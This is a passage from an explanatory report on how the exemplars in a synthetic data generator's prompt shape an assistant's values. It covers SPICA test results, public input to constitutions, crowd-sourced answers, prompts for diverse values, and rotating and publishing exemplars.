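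In the final test with GPT-4o, exemplars chosen by similarity alone raised the two Democratic groups' ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale, compared with no exemplars, and lowered the two Republican groups' ratings by 0.07 and 0.11 points. With SPICA, all four groups' ratings were 0.05 to 0.10 points higher than without exemplars. Both Republican groups rated SPICA 0.16 points above the similarity method.

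These gains are small, and the evidence for them is weak. At most 20 people per group took part in this comparison. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the four groups, which could easily be chance, and no method was significantly better when averaged over all groups. Llama 3 8B showed no reliable gain. Some ratings in the bank of examples also came from only two people per group.

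SPICA widens the group that chooses the exemplars, but a language model wrote all the answers. It also selects exemplars while the assistant is in use. To apply the idea to a data generator, the company would have to choose one group's exemplars for each of its 20,000 records, or mix them and accept that its assistant will sometimes be frank and sometimes evasive. Chen and colleagues warn that serving each group its own values could deepen social divisions.

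### Public input and collections of cases

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried the kind of wider consultation that Sun and colleagues recommended for their principles. They had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a constitution. The participants wrote only general statements, though, so whoever wrote the exemplars could still decide how frank the assistant should be, unless the public also voted on sample answers.

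Such answers would be fairly easy to collect. Thousands of volunteers wrote them for OpenAssistant, and in Community Alignment at least ten people judged the same answers for more than 2,500 requests. Many judges also explained their choices in writing. A developer could take exemplars from the answers most people preferred, or from those that divided them, and include the explanations as reasons.

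It is getting harder to be sure that people wrote such material themselves. Kilcher and colleagues suspected in 2023 that some volunteers might have used automated tools, and Schaeffer and colleagues had the same problem with their pilot. If contributors paste in answers from a popular assistant, a collection credited to a thousand people may mostly reflect the style of one company's model.

For that reason it may work better to have a model draft the options openly and let people choose. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%. Models learned a range of values better from preference data built this way than from answers sampled from 21 models. The staff member could use the same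 instruction before writing an exemplar, to see which positions the first draft had ignored.

Varying only the wording of a prompt achieves less. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the answers' embeddings more than tripled. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

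### Rotating and publishing exemplars

SELF-INSTRUCT already rotated its exemplars by drawing six of the 175 hand-written tasks at random for each prompt, which allows about 37 billion combinations. Rotation reduces the effect of any one task, as in the last column of the table of slanted authors, but it can't add a point of view that is missing from all 175.

Varying the exemplars from prompt to prompt makes their influence easier to test. If the program stores which exemplars were in the prompt for each record, the company can compare the answers written with a particular exemplar to those written without it. With a fixed set of five, the company has to generate extra datasets to make the same comparison.

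Publishing exemplars takes almost no effort and lets outsiders criticise them, as nostalgebraist did with the persona from the 2021 prompt. It also makes them easier to copy. Anthropic has released its constitution into the public domain, so any developer may put the text into a generator's prompt, just as Stanford's researchers did with the SELF-INSTRUCT tasks. If Anthropic publishes its five exemplars, it should also name the generator and include a few hundred of the resulting answers, so that other developers can check how the exemplars affect the output before using them.
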